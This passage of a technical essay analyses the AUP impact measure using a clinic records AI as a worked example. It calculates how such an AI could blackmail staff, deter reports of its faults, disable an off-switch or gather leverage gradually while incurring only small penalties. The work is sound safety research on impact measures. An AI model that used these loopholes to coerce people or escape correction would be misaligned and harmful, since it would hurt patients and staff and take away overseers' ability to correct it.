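Neither limit works across separate AIs. If a software company supplies the same record-keeping AI to 1,000 clinics, each copy calculates the penalty from its own abilities. Each could extort one night of computing time for a penalty of 0.0134, and no copy would incur a penalty for the other 999 threats. Turner hoped that a good impact measure would keep the combined impact of several AIs within the sum of their budgets. With 1,000 copies, that sum would be large and would still leave out the harm to patients.

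Copies that share what they extort can gain much more. Suppose 50 copies pool their computing time, and each successful threat adds 2 points to every copy's ability. If all 50 make threats at once, each copy's ability rises from 100 to 200. A copy that expects the other 49 threats to succeed would reach 198 by doing nothing, so its own threat adds 2 points and incurs a penalty of 0.67 × 2/198, or about 0.007. The 50 penalties total about 0.34, half the 0.67 that a single AI would incur for doubling its ability in one action, even though all 50 copies double theirs.

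### Would an honest request do as well?

The clinic comparison isn't entirely fair to AUP because it sets a large honest gain against a small coerced one. If one night of computing time is enough to merge the records, the AI could just ask for it. A request that is certain to succeed would score the same 0.99 as the threat, and it would be the better option if threatening the manager added any risk. Small honest requests like this are often available, so the cases that should worry a designer are those where people would refuse the request but give in to a threat.

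In those cases, AUP doesn't favour the request. Let p be the chance that the manager agrees, and assume that a refusal changes nothing. The expected reward is p and the expected gain in ability is 2p points, so the net reward is p × (1 − 0.02λ). At the default weight, with illustrative values for p:

| Approach | Chance that the manager agrees | Penalty | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite request | 50% | 0.007 | 0.49 |
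| Threat to release appointment times | 70% | 0.009 | 0.69 |
| Threat to release psychiatric notes | 95% | 0.013 | 0.94 |

At any weight below 50, the AI does best with whichever approach is most likely to work. Above 50, all three approaches are worse than doing nothing. No weight makes the AI prefer the polite request. It might ask politely first, but it would still make the threat if the manager said no.

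Turner doubted that an AI under AUP would choose plans with "almost maximally offensive components". The commenter replied that they had no good sense of what such an AI would do and asked for examples with real goals. Turner said he was working on a long series of essays to explain his intuitions. In the table, however, the most offensive threat works best because it is the most likely to get the manager to agree. The severity of the harm could count against a threat only if it changed how people responded to the AI.

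A threat might well raise the AI's chance of being shut down, because someone who receives a horrifying threat has good reason to call for help. Even a modest chance of detection can add a lot to the measured impact of a small threat. In the comparison with waiting, if the normal chance of shutdown is 5 per cent, the AI's expected ability is 95 without a threat. If a threat for one night of computing time raises the chance of shutdown to 20 per cent, expected ability falls to 0.80 × 102, or 81.6, and the penalty is about 0.095, seven times what it would be without detection. If the chance of shutdown rises to about 35 per cent, the penalty for the threat equals the penalty for the honest route with the server.

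A shutdown risk of about 7 per cent still cancels out a 2-point gain, but as the risk rises further, the penalty soon exceeds what it would be without detection. Detection therefore works better against small threats than against large ones, as long as the threatened person speaks up.

The commenter's suggestion of secrecy addresses this point. The AI could threaten the patient whose file it holds, rather than the manager, and demand both the password to an online computing account and the patient's silence. If the patient obeys, the chance of shutdown stays at 5 per cent. If the account gives the AI 2 per cent more ability, the penalty is again 0.0134. A patient who would lose a great deal if the file were released is also the most likely to stay silent.

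## The case that the penalty should watch people's options, not the AI's

When an AI threatens to expose a patient's private file unless they give up a password, the patient loses the option of keeping both the password and their privacy. AUP has no term for that loss. Some critics think an impact measure should start with such losses, because its purpose is to protect what people can do.

### What a threat takes away

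Suppose the clinic AI wants the manager to sign off a batch of its filing as correct. At first the manager can sign or refuse, and a patient's psychiatric notes stay private either way. Then the AI threatens to publish the notes unless the manager signs. The manager can still keep the notes private by signing, but the threat has made refusing a worse option because the AI would then publish them.

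The threat removes the manager's option to refuse to sign and still keep the notes private. Each remains possible alone, so a measure that checked them separately would detect no loss.

A penalty based on people's options also distinguishes threats from offers, because an offer adds an option and removes none. AUP penalizes threats and offers equally if they win the same concession.

Taking away an option isn't always wrong, though. A records system that locks an account after five wrong passwords takes an option away from the staff, but the clinic probably wants that. A penalty on lost options would discourage some sensible rules as well as threats.

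### Three threats in the clinic

The AI's own attainable utilities reflect the manager's loss only if the threatened harm, or the concession, also changes what the AI can do. Three versions of the clinic case show how much this varies. The figures use the 2019 formula with the waiting comparison and the default weight of 0.67.

In each version, the AI sets up a program that carries out the harm if the manager refuses. The program matters because, in the calculation, the AI does nothing during the wait and so would never carry out the harm itself. Assume that the manager refuses 10 per cent of the time, that nobody punishes the AI for making the threat, and that a signature helps with none of the 30 auxiliary goals.

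In the first version, the program will erase the clinic's records unless the manager signs. The auxiliary goals also depend on those records, and losing the records would cut the AI's ability to achieve those goals from 100 to 40. Its expected ability is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40, or 94, and the penalty is 0.67 × 6/100, or about 0.040.

In the second, the program will publish the psychiatric notes. The AI keeps its own copy, so its ability stays at 100 whatever the manager does, and the penalty is zero.

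The third threat only deters. The manager has found a fault in the AI and is about to report it to the software company, and the AI threatens to publish the notes if the manager does so. The penalty depends on how the company would respond to a report. If it would restrict the AI's access, a report would reduce the AI's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals from 100 to 60. The threat prevents the report 90 per cent of the time, which raises expected ability from 60 to 96 and gives a penalty of 0.67 × 36/60, or 0.402. If the company would only correct the fault, the AI's ability is 100 with or without the threat, and the penalty is zero.

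| Threat | AI's ability without and with the threat | Penalty | Manager's options before | Manager's options after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the records | 100, 94 | 0.040 | sign or refuse, records safe | sign, or refuse and lose the records |
| Publish the notes | 100, 100 | 0 | sign or refuse, notes private | sign, or refuse and expose the patient |
| Deter a report that would lead to restrictions | 60, 96 | 0.402 | report or stay silent, notes private | stay silent, or report and expose the patient |
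| Deter a report that would lead to a repair | 100, 100 | 0 | report or stay silent, notes private | stay silent, or report and expose the patient |

The manager loses the same kind of option in every row, and loses as much in the last row as in the third. The large penalty in the third row supports Turner, since it comes from the approval incentive and protects the manager's ability to report a dangerous AI. But that penalty arises because the restrictions would have hurt the AI.

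The penalty in the first row is also odd because it shrinks as the threat becomes more reliable. It comes entirely from the chance that the manager refuses and the program erases the records. If the manager refused half of the time, the penalty would be 0.201. If the manager were so frightened that they always signed, the program would never erase anything and the penalty would be zero.

A commenter on TurnTrout's 2018 post gave a much more extreme example of harm that the auxiliary goals might miss. If the goals depend only on how people behave, an AI could kill everyone and replace them with robots that behaved as the people would have, and its scores on those goals would hardly change.

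### When only the primary goal benefits

The AI has a motive for the threats with zero penalties in the table, and the auxiliary goals don't capture it. A signature could earn the AI primary reward, and a manager who stays silent about a fault may protect the reward it already expects. Turner's defence, that an AI has no motive for a threat that gains it no ability, is therefore a good answer only to pointless threats.

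Another commenter on TurnTrout's post noticed that the 2019 formula favours this pattern. Under AUP, the ideal action helps with the real reward but, for every other goal, is no more useful than doing nothing. Filing a lab result comes close to this, as does a threat that wins a narrow enough concession.

Turner himself described a version of this problem in 2020 and called it an auxiliary loophole. He imagined an AI whose only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. The AI builds a machine that monitors its behaviour and intervenes only when the AI starts working toward survival, limiting it to its original chance of surviving. The AI's ability to achieve its primary goal can then rise enormously while its measured ability to survive stays the same.

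An extortionist could use the same trick with much less engineering. Suppose the clinic AI demands that the manager buy a larger server and lock it to run only the filing program. The server raises the AI's ability to achieve its primary goal from 100 to 120 and leaves its other abilities at 100, so the penalty is zero. Without the lock, all the abilities would rise to 120 and the penalty would be 0.134. The manager faces the same threat and pays for the same server in both cases, and might find the lock reassuring.

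### Tracking the primary goal instead

Turner's remedy was to replace the auxiliary goals with the primary goal, so that the penalty would measure any increase in the AI's ability to achieve that goal. The simplest version uses the 2019 formula with the primary goal as the only goal on the list. The locked server then incurs a penalty of 0.67 × 20/100, or 0.134, and the AI gains nothing from the lock.

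Turner considered the objection that the AI, which tries to maximize its reward after the penalty, might become better at that while its ability to earn the primary reward stayed flat. He answered that the penalty only subtracts, so the most the AI could collect after penalties is never more than the most it could collect without them. Limiting the maximum without penalties therefore also limits the maximum after them. Further changes to this formula led to the increase-only version.

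The remedy addresses the AI's hidden gain but not the manager's lost option. It also removes some of the protection that the random goals provided. In the first row of the table, the AI's penalty was 0.040 because erasing the records would have damaged its other abilities. The increase-only version ignores decreases, so it would not penalize the AI for putting the records at risk.

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, made a broader objection in the comments on the last post of Turner's 2020 essay series. AUP with random goals can avoid side effects by penalizing decreases in ability, but she argued that a version that tracks the AI's own reward can't do so "even in principle". A random set of goals has a decent chance of covering the things people care about. The AI's own reward usually leaves many of them out, which is why an impact measure is needed.

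Krakovna's example is an AI that earns reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. If it carelessly lets one escape, the resulting pandemic might kill most people without improving the AI's ability to design viruses. The penalty would then discourage the AI from reading biology textbooks, which would make it better at designing viruses, but not from causing the pandemic.

Turner agreed that his remedy was wrong for many kinds of side effect. He was thinking about very capable AIs. He considered power-seeking the more urgent danger with them, and he worried that such an AI would find loopholes in any set of random goals. A smart enough AI would also realize that breaking things gets it into trouble, so it would be careful as long as people still had power over it.

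Krakovna's objection is stronger for accidents than for extortion, because the AI in her laboratory example gains nothing from the pandemic, whereas the clinic AI makes its threat to gain something. If that gain lasts, a penalty that tracks the AI's primary goal penalizes it. The objection still applies to concessions with only an immediate benefit, and to the harm done when a threat fails and the notes come out. The threat may also frighten the manager without getting the AI into trouble.

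Krakovna also expected the remedy to set the reward and the penalty against each other. Depending on the penalty weight, the AI might either do nothing or pursue its reward as if there were no penalty. She proposed a test in which an AI can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty would get the AI to put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world, while a bad one would have it switch between doing nothing and taking over the world as the weight changed, much as the clinic AI in the earlier example went straight from doing nothing to making threats.

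Turner thought the idea behind his equations was sounder than the equations. He compared it to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month, but warning that they would be fired for increasing production capacity. Another commenter asked whether an increase would include forcing the workers to stay longer, or spreading propaganda so that other people handed over their paperclips. Turner said these were good questions and put off answering them. They matter for coercion because a manager could get more paperclips by bullying the workers, without buying any machines.

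### Why Turner used the AI's ability as a stand-in

In 2018 Turner defined impact as "change to our ability to achieve goals". Measuring people's ability would fit that definition, and he considered doing so for humanity as a whole. He rejected the idea because it was "pretty complicated" and because he thought using the AI's own ability as a proxy led to better behaviour.

The proxy has a large practical advantage because an AI can estimate its own abilities without knowing who people are or what they want. Turner was especially pleased with this feature, and measuring people's abilities instead would lose some of it.

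Another problem, which a commenter on the 2018 proposal pointed out, is that an AI penalized for any change in what people can achieve would never help them do anything. It would be penalized even for teaching the clinic's manager a faster way to find records. A designer could avoid this by penalizing only losses, but would still need to decide whose losses count and how to measure them.

The proxy should work best when people act through the AI. Turner made a similar point about SafeLife, a computer game that researchers use to study side effects. He suggested treating the AI as people's only way to affect a level of the game, so that it preserves their abilities by preserving its own. He said that where this stops being true is a great question.

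The clinic example falls on both sides of that boundary. The staff use the AI to find and file records, so erasing the records would reduce what both the AI and the staff can do. But the manager can refuse a demand without the AI's help, and the AI doesn't use the patient's privacy, so the proxy misses the loss of either.

In 2020 the commenter who had asked about the factory raised a more general objection. People need to stay able to pursue their own goals, but Turner's penalty restricts the AI's ability to pursue its goal, and the commenter asked why that should protect people's ability. They saw one possible link, that an AI with little power leaves everyone else about as able as they would have been without it. But they doubted that the penalty would keep the AI's power low unless it was so strong that the AI did nothing. Turner agreed that people's ability has to be preserved. His case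 for protecting it indirectly rests on the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which doesn't cover one manager's lost option.

In 2021, Turner proposed something partway between the two approaches for an AI that serves several people. In his example, one person wants tea and another wants coffee, and the AI can make some of each or commit itself permanently to one. His proposal rewards the AI for staying able to produce what each person wants, in case they later renegotiate. This takes people's goals into account, but it still measures the AI's ability to achieve them. An AI that was blackmailing the coffee drinker could still make coffee, so the threat need not lower its reward. Turner noted that this ability means nothing if people can no longer correct the AI.

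### Measuring people's ability directly

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing, as AUP does, but penalizes only negative effects on a set of estimated values. The AI's gain from a threat would therefore add nothing to the penalty. The threat would be penalized only if one of those values stood for something that the manager or the patient loses.

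A designer could also start from Overman and Bayati's generalized AUP, which allows any scoring function in place of the AI's Q-values. That function could score people's options, if someone knew how to write it.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, offer a way to write one. They go further than a penalty and give the AI no task reward at all, only the objective of increasing human power. A person's power depends on how many different goals they can reach, and how reliably. If V is the chance that a person achieves a given goal when they aim for it, their power in bits is:

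W = log₂ Σ V²

Because the sum covers every possible goal, the AI doesn't need to know which one the person has. The paper suggests an exponent of 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

The AI does need a model of how people respond to it. In the 2025 version, the AI assumes people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't committed to avoiding. This assumption, which isn't meant to be realistic, gives the AI a reason to make commitments, because people can make plans based on what they know it won't do.

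This assumption has a strange result in the clinic case. There are four possible outcomes, since the manager can sign or refuse and the notes can stay private or come out. Suppose that each outcome is a possible goal, that there is no discounting, and that the manager is otherwise rational and can't publish the notes. Suppose also that an AI without commitments would in fact leave the notes alone.

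| What the AI has committed to | Outcomes the manager can reliably choose | Manager's power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | −1 bit |
| Never publishing the notes | sign with notes private, refuse with notes private | 1 bit |
| Publishing them if and only if the manager refuses | sign with notes private, refuse with notes published | 1 bit |

With no commitment, the manager expects publication either way and might as well choose at random. They reach each of the two private outcomes half the time they aim for it, so their power is log₂(0.25 + 0.25), or −1. A promise raises the manager's power by 2 bits. A binding threat raises it by the same amount, because the manager again knows exactly what will follow from each choice. The threat removes the option of refusing with the notes private, but it adds another outcome in its place, and the formula counts the two equally.

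If the manager could publish the notes too, the formula would register the threat. All four outcomes would be available under the promise (2 bits), but only three under the threat (about 1.58 bits). The measure therefore registers a threat more readily when the victim could already have brought about the threatened outcome.

This example covers only the manager at a single moment. The full objective adds up the power of everyone affected over time and gives more weight to those who have the least. A patient whose notes become public might lose a job or a home and have fewer options for years, and the AI would have to count that. It would also have less reason to want the signature, since it earns no reward for filing.

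Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, explicitly criticize AUP for measuring what an action forecloses from the agent's perspective rather than what people are capable of. This version of the objective drops the assumption that people expect the worst. The designer instead supplies a model of how people with each goal behave, including how they adapt to the AI's past actions.

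A threat's effect then depends on that model. With the same four outcomes, a manager who trusts the AI starts with 1 bit of power. If the AI makes a threat it would certainly carry out, the manager can still choose between two outcomes and keeps 1 bit. If the AI is bluffing and the model predicts that the manager will believe it, a manager who wanted to refuse and keep the notes private signs instead. Refusing wouldn't get the notes published either, because the AI is bluffing, so signing is the only outcome the manager can reliably reach, and their power falls to zero. If the model predicts that the manager will call the bluff, the manager keeps 1 bit.

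By this narrow measure, the manager loses more from a successful bluff than from a sincere threat. A designer could correct this by giving extra weight to outcomes in which the notes stay private. But the designer would then have to tell the AI which outcomes people care about, and Turner chose to measure the AI's own abilities partly to avoid that.

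## Whether the AI gains leverage or already holds it

Most of the penalties worked out so far assume that the clinic AI would lose its chance to threaten the manager if it did nothing. This assumption is odd because the AI's job is to keep the records, and it will still have the patient's file tomorrow. If the AI could make the threat at any time, it has held leverage, meaning coercive leverage it could already use before the action in question.

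AUP penalizes changes in the AI's ability, so Turner's argument that extortion is a gain in power works best for leverage the AI doesn't have yet. For leverage it already has, the same formula gives a very different result.

### A threat that can wait

Suppose an auxiliary goal pays nothing until the manager gives in and 1 per step from then on. The manager is certain to give in one step after the threat, and the AI could make the same threat at any later time. At a discount of 0.996, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 250, so the published formula gives:

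- threatening now: 0.996 × 250 = 249
- doing nothing for one step, then threatening: 0.996² × 250 = 248.004
- change in ability: 0.996, or about 0.4 per cent
- penalty: 0.67 × 0.996/248.004 ≈ 0.0027

This is the same as the penalty for filing a lab result.

The penalty is so small because "doing nothing" lasts only one step in the formula. The Q-value of doing nothing measures how well the AI can achieve the goal if it follows the best policy after that step, and here the best policy is to threaten the manager. So the formula compares an AI that threatens the manager now with one that does so one step later.

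The size of the demand also drops out. Whatever the manager would concede, waiting one step delays it by one step and reduces its value by 0.4 per cent. If each of the following demands were the only one available to the AI, the penalties would be:

| Demand | Ability if the manager gives in | Penalty if the chance would vanish | Penalty if the chance would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One night of computing time | 102 | 0.0134 | 0.0027 |
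| A permanent server | 130 | 0.201 | 0.0027 |
| Everything the AI could use | 250 | 1.005 | 0.0027 |

The earlier worry was that AUP would steer an AI toward small demands backed by horrifying threats. If the AI already holds the leverage, it has no reason to keep its demands small either.

A higher penalty weight doesn't solve this. For the penalty to outweigh a primary reward of 1, λ would have to be about 250, and the AI would then also stop filing lab results. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 doesn't help either, because it raises the penalty for the threat to about 0.074 but also raises the penalty for filing to 0.067. Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors made their agent incur a substantial penalty just for moving around, because its abilities then depended heavily on its immediate surroundings.

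### Leverage the AI has yet to acquire

The same arithmetic shows when the penalty becomes large. Suppose that an action brings the concession k steps closer than doing nothing would. The AI's ability after doing nothing is then 0.996ᵏ times its ability after the action, and the proportional change is:

(1/0.996)ᵏ − 1

| Steps saved (k) | Change in ability | Penalty at the default weight |
|---|---|---|
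| 1 | 0.4% | 0.0027 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.027 |
| 100 | 49% | 0.33 |
| 250 | 172% | 1.15 |

An AI without access to the psychiatric notes might need 100 steps to guess the archive's password. If it came across the password in an email and used it at once, it would save those 100 steps and incur a penalty of 0.33. (Guessing the password one step at a time raises a separate problem, since no single step changes its ability by much.)

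The penalty is larger still when the chance is brief. Suppose this AI can get more computing time honestly, but only at the clinic's next budget, in about 229 steps. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step from then on, its ability is about 100. Now suppose a technician leaves the archive unlocked for a single step. If the AI copies the notes now and threatens the manager on the next step, its ability is 0.996² × 250, or about 248. If it does nothing, the archive is locked again and its ability is about 100. The penalty for copying the notes is 0.67 × 148/100, or about 0.99.

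This is nearly 370 times the penalty for using leverage the AI already holds, which supports Turner. But this larger penalty applies to copying the notes. Once the AI has them, the penalty for making the threat is only 0.0027. If the clinic had given the AI the notes as part of its job, the AI would not have had to copy them, which is the step AUP penalizes heavily.

### What waiting repairs

The off-switch example from Turner and colleagues has the same gap. If the AI disables the switch right away, its ability to stay on changes by only 1. Dividing that by 249, its ability after one idle step, again gives a penalty of 0.0027. They wrote that the one-step comparison is too lenient when the best policies for the auxiliary goals would produce the increase in ability at the next step anyway. In their tests, an agent that relied on this comparison disabled its off-switch.

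Their remedy, the waiting comparison, works in that example because the shutdown happens during the wait. For a threat, the result depends on what people would do in the meantime. Suppose that the extra computing time would raise the clinic AI's ability from 100 to 120, and that the manager is certain to give in. If the AI can still make the threat after waiting, its ability at that point is 0.996 × 120, or 119.52. Dividing by ability after the wait alone gives:

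| What would happen during the wait without a threat | Ability after the wait alone | Ability after the threat and the wait | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 119.52 | 120 | 0.0027 |
| The clinic has a 50% chance of locking the file away | 109.76 | 120 | 0.063 |
| The clinic locks the file away | 100 | 120 | 0.134 |
| The clinic has a 90% chance of shutting the AI down | 11.95 | 120 | 6.06 |

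In the last row, the AI also demands that the manager leave it running. The penalty is very large because the AI would otherwise have lost nearly all its ability to achieve goals. The waiting comparison is therefore most effective against threats that stop people from correcting the AI, the kind Turner cares about most. It has no effect in the first row, and a longer wait wouldn't change that.

The wait has to be long enough for people to act. Turner and colleagues found that its exact length didn't affect their results as long as the relevant events could happen within it, which took a few steps in their small worlds. In the clinic, if an audit in three months would take the file away from the AI, the leverage would look permanent in a comparison made after a week.

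Because the 2018 version waits only until the end of a fixed period, its penalty captures less and less long-term impact as the end approaches. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists this as a flaw, since an AI might put off harmful actions until then. If the clinic's staff take 20 steps to respond to a warning sign, and the AI makes its threat 10 steps before the end, the calculation misses their response. Turner suggested that people could commit to shutting down an AI that did nothing for a long time and then started acting again, but he wasn't sure how far to trust this.

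### An AI that could already seize control

In 2018, a commenter raised the problem of held leverage with Turner, using the example of a much more powerful AI. The AI could almost certainly seize control from people whenever it wanted, but people will soon confine it in a way that greatly reduces its abilities. If it does nothing now, it can still seize control on the next step. The commenter asked whether the penalty for seizing control could therefore be arbitrarily small.

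Turner replied that the 2018 version calculates two penalties, one immediately after the action and one after the wait, and uses the larger. An AI that did nothing would be confined by the end of the wait, so seizing control would make a large difference. He also argued that the immediate penalty is not negligible, because gaining an extra step of control is a lot compared with making a paperclip, which the 2018 version uses as its unit of impact.

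The clinic's numbers partly support this second reply. If making the threat one step earlier changes the AI's ability from 119.52 to 120, and a paperclip changes it by 0.1, the threat uses 0.48 / 0.1 = 4.8 units. A budget of four units would block it. But any useful task that takes a step uses about as much, so that budget would also block the filing.

The commenter then proposed a harder case, in which people plan to shut the AI down in 100 steps. The AI seizes control now and adds an irreversible instruction to its own code that will shut it down at the planned time. By the end of a long wait the AI is off either way, so the waiting comparison shows no difference, and the immediate comparison shows little because the AI could have seized control a step later.

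Turner agreed that this was trickier. He pointed out that under the 2018 rules an AI that is certain to be shut down does nothing, because its unit of impact is zero. He also expected his check on evasive actions to catch the added instruction, since shutting itself down does nothing for the AI's primary goal.

Suppose a clinic will replace its records AI in 100 steps whatever happens, and the AI threatens the manager to get extra computing time until then. The AI doesn't need to take an evasive step, so there is none for Turner's check to detect. The rule about certain shutdown would prevent the threat, but it would also prevent any honest work in the AI's last 100 steps. The 2019 formula has no such rule. It compares the threat with waiting, and the AI's ability is zero at the end either way, so the comparison wouldn't reflect the 100 steps the manager had spent under blackmail.

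### When people start to take the leverage away

Leverage the AI already holds can later drop out of the baseline. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes an AI that thinks a person is unlikely to switch it off. Disabling the switch would incur only a light penalty, but the AI has no need to do so. Once the AI sees the person getting the switch ready, doing nothing would lead to shutdown, so the penalty for preventing it jumps.

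The same would happen in the clinic if the manager announced that the AI would lose access to patient files at the end of the week. Before the announcement, the penalty for the threat is 0.0027. Afterwards, the waiting comparison measures the threat against a future in which the AI has no file, and the penalty rises to 0.134. This happens only if the AI believes the announcement and the wait extends past the end of the week.

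A designer could use this by making access expire by default. If the AI received each file for a single task and then lost access to it, doing nothing would usually leave the AI without leverage. The staff would have to renew access without a request from the AI, because a request, even for honest work, would also restore its chance to threaten someone, and AUP would penalize the difference from doing nothing.

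Another approach is to protect the most important things separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives people's access to the off-switch its own term, apart from the AUP term, so protecting the switch doesn't depend on whether disabling it counts as a change in ability. But that term covers only the switch. The patient's file would need its own protection, which the designer would have to think of in advance.

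### The penalty for giving leverage up

Because AUP penalizes losses as well as gains, it can also discourage an AI from giving up leverage. Suppose the clinic AI could use the file to extort a permanent server, which would raise its ability on every auxiliary goal from 100 to 130. Suppose also that the threat works only once, because the manager would secure the records afterwards. If the AI does nothing for one step, its ability is 0.996 × 130, or 129.48. Its options under the one-step comparison are:

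- demand the server: ability rises to 130, for a penalty of 0.0027
- demand one night of computing time: ability falls to 102, for a penalty of 0.14
- delete its copy of the file and make no threat: ability falls to 100, for a penalty of 0.15

Deleting the file, which the patient would want, incurs the largest penalty, while making the largest demand incurs by far the smallest. The AI can still avoid any penalty by doing nothing, so AUP doesn't force it to threaten anyone, but AUP does give it an incentive to keep the means of doing so.

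This effect sometimes protects people. If the AI used its one threat to get the manager to approve its filing, it could no longer use the file for any of the auxiliary goals. Its ability to achieve those goals would fall from 129.48 to 100, and the penalty would again be about 0.15. So AUP can penalize an AI for using leverage it already holds to get something narrow, even though it barely penalizes using that leverage to get something useful for every goal. The protection disappears if the AI can keep the file and make another demand, as blackmailers often do.

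The increase-only version ignores losses, so an AI could delete the file for free. It also treats the threat itself differently, because it divides by what the AI would forgo by idling for one step. Take the earlier goal that pays 1 per step once the manager gives in, and make it the AI's primary goal:

- best total after the threat: 250
- best total after doing nothing for one step: 249
- divisor: 249 − 248.004 = 0.996
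- penalty: λ × 1/0.996, or 0.673 at the default weight

This is 250 times the penalty under the 2019 formula. Turner chose the divisor partly so that the penalty wouldn't vanish when an action changed the AI's ability by only a small proportion.

But the calculation would be the same for any action that is the AI's best option and pays off only later, including an honest application for more computing time. The increase-only version penalizes held leverage because it penalizes every such step toward a lasting gain. The AI incurs the penalty only once, while the concession is worth 249 in primary reward, so the designer would have to set λ above 248 to make the threat unprofitable.

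### An AI that sees everything coming

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more general version of the problem in the Alignment Newsletter in March 2020. In Turner's theory, an event has an impact on an agent when it changes what the agent expects to be able to achieve. Shah pointed out that no event has an impact on an agent that plans perfectly in a deterministic world, where every action has exactly one result, because the agent already knows everything it will do and what will follow.

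Suppose the clinic AI knows on its first step that it will be able to threaten the manager 30 steps later. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step after the manager concedes, the AI's ability to achieve the goal starts at about 221 and rises to 249 by the time it makes the threat, but only because the reward is closer. The AI expected this increase, so by this standard the threat has no impact.

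Shah saw two ways the actual formulas avoid this result. One is to track auxiliary goals, for which the AI isn't following the best policy. Its ability to achieve them therefore does change as it acts, although a clever AI could game the measurement. The other is to compare the AI's expectations with "dumber" ones, such as what it could achieve after a step of doing nothing. Shah objected that this fails to use what the AI understands about the world.

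The dumber comparison is still useful when an opportunity is brief. Even if the AI had always known that the technician would leave the archive unlocked, copying the notes would incur a penalty of 0.99, because the AI would lose the opportunity if it idled for a single step. Shah's objection is strongest when the AI already holds the leverage, because a perfect planner expects to use it and idling for one step barely delays that.

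Turner answered that he meant power as people intuitively judge it, based on opportunities that a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and exploit. By that standard, an AI that gains a great deal of money becomes more powerful even if it always knew it would. This reply is reasonable for money, but it doesn't resolve the case of the patient's file. A dishonest clerk with the same access could easily think of blackmail, so even by the intuitive standard the AI had that power before it made the threat.

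Shah also replied that if designers could rely on an intuitive standard, many other ideas would work, such as rewarding an AI for being nice. Turner thought power was easier to define without reference to human values. The discussion continued in private, and Turner later clarified that he was defending the concept. He thought the concept should only slightly raise anyone's confidence that a formula based on it would work for a superintelligent AI.

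Real AIs don't foresee every opportunity, but learning about one can also turn new leverage into leverage the AI already holds. Suppose the clinic AI opens letters that it would otherwise never see, and one in 100 contains a secret that it could use to extort 20 points of ability from the manager. Before opening a letter, it expects to gain 0.01 × 20, or 0.2 points, so the penalty for opening it is about 0.0013. If the letter contains a secret, the AI's ability has already risen by the time it considers a threat, and the penalty for the threat is 0.0027.

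The penalties for opening 100 letters add up to 0.134, the full penalty for a 20-point gain. In that sense, AUP counts the leverage correctly on average. However, the AI incurs those penalties whether or not it ever threatens anyone, so they can discourage it from opening letters but not from using what it finds.

### What the AI has on its first day

The AI's starting position therefore matters. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner considered whether an AI with an inaccurate model of the world might have a large impact by mistake, and thought it unlikely, "assuming we don't initially put the agent near means of great impact". Whether the formula prevents deliberate coercion depends on the same assumption, because if a designer gives an AI the means to coerce people, the formula includes those means in its baseline from the first step.

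Turner also considered AIs that start with vast power. The extreme case is an AI with perfect control over every particle in the universe. It could undo anything it did, so making a paperclip wouldn't change its abilities. The unit of impact would be zero, and the 2018 rules would make the AI do nothing. Turner called this result trivial and didn't think it represented how AUP generally behaves.

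His second case is closer to the clinic's. An AI with a solar system's worth of computing hardware would have roughly the same impact budget as a weaker one, because the unit of impact adjusts to the AI's circumstances. It might still make several times as many paperclips, because it could use the budget more efficiently. Leverage an AI already holds over people could have a similar effect. An AI that could already frighten the manager could get more done within the same budget than one that had to persuade them.

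Many useful jobs put an AI in this position. A records system has to hold private files, and an assistant that manages email has to read it. The clinic could keep the psychiatric notes on a separate system, but the AI couldn't manage the clinic's records if it were denied every file that someone would pay to keep private.

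## Whether leverage built up gradually escapes the penalty

Even if a clinic limits what its AI holds on the first day, the AI could gather leverage gradually after that. AUP judges each action separately, so if no single action changes the AI's abilities by much, the AI might seem able to become dangerous without ever incurring a noticeable penalty.

### Why splitting up a gain doesn't hide it

Turner considered this worry in 2018 and argued that dividing a plan into smaller steps can only increase its total penalty. Suppose the clinic AI's ability rises from 100 to 130 in ten steps. The ten changes must add up to at least 30 points, and they add up to more if its ability ever falls along the way. This is the triangle inequality, which also explains why a journey with stops is never shorter than the direct route. Writing A₀ for the AI's ability if it does nothing and A₁ to A₁₀ for its ability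 after each step:

|A₁₀ − A₀| ≤ |A₁ − A₀| + |A₂ − A₁| + … + |A₁₀ − A₉|

The argument works only if each comparison starts where the previous one ended. The 2018 formula meets this condition. For the third step of a plan, it compares stopping after three steps with stopping after two, then waiting until the same moment in both cases. The comparisons therefore form an unbroken chain from doing nothing to completing the plan.

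Turner proved that returning a gain adds to the total penalty instead of cancelling it, so honest work can be penalized more than extortion. Suppose the manager lends the AI the clinic's computers on ten nights, each loan adds 2 points of ability, and the AI returns them every morning. Under the 2019 formula, each loan and return together add about 0.027 to the penalty, for a total of 0.265 over the ten nights. Extorting a permanent server worth 30 points adds 0.201.

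The 2018 version also counts earlier impact from the same period, because an AI that keeps making new plans might otherwise ignore penalties it had already incurred. Turner imagined a button with an expected gain of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1. If the AI considered only future penalties, it would press again after every failure, possibly forever. The 2019 formula doesn't count past impact, so the AI weighs each new demand only against the penalty for that demand.

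### How the divisor makes gradual growth cheaper

The 2019 formula also weakens the argument from the triangle inequality. It divides each change by the AI's ability at that moment, so the penalty for each further point falls as the AI becomes more powerful. A gain of 10 points incurs a penalty of 0.067 when the AI's ability is 100, but half that when its ability is 200.

The size of this discount follows from the published formula if every auxiliary goal benefits equally and doing nothing would leave the AI's ability where it was. If ability grows by a factor G in n steps, each multiplying it by the same amount, the total penalty is:

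λ × n × (G^(1/n) − 1)

As the steps become smaller, this approaches λ × ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table leaves out the weight λ.

| Total growth | One action | Ten steps | Limit of very small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Double | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Tenfold | 9.00 | 2.59 | 2.30 |
| Hundredfold | 99.00 | 5.85 | 4.61 |

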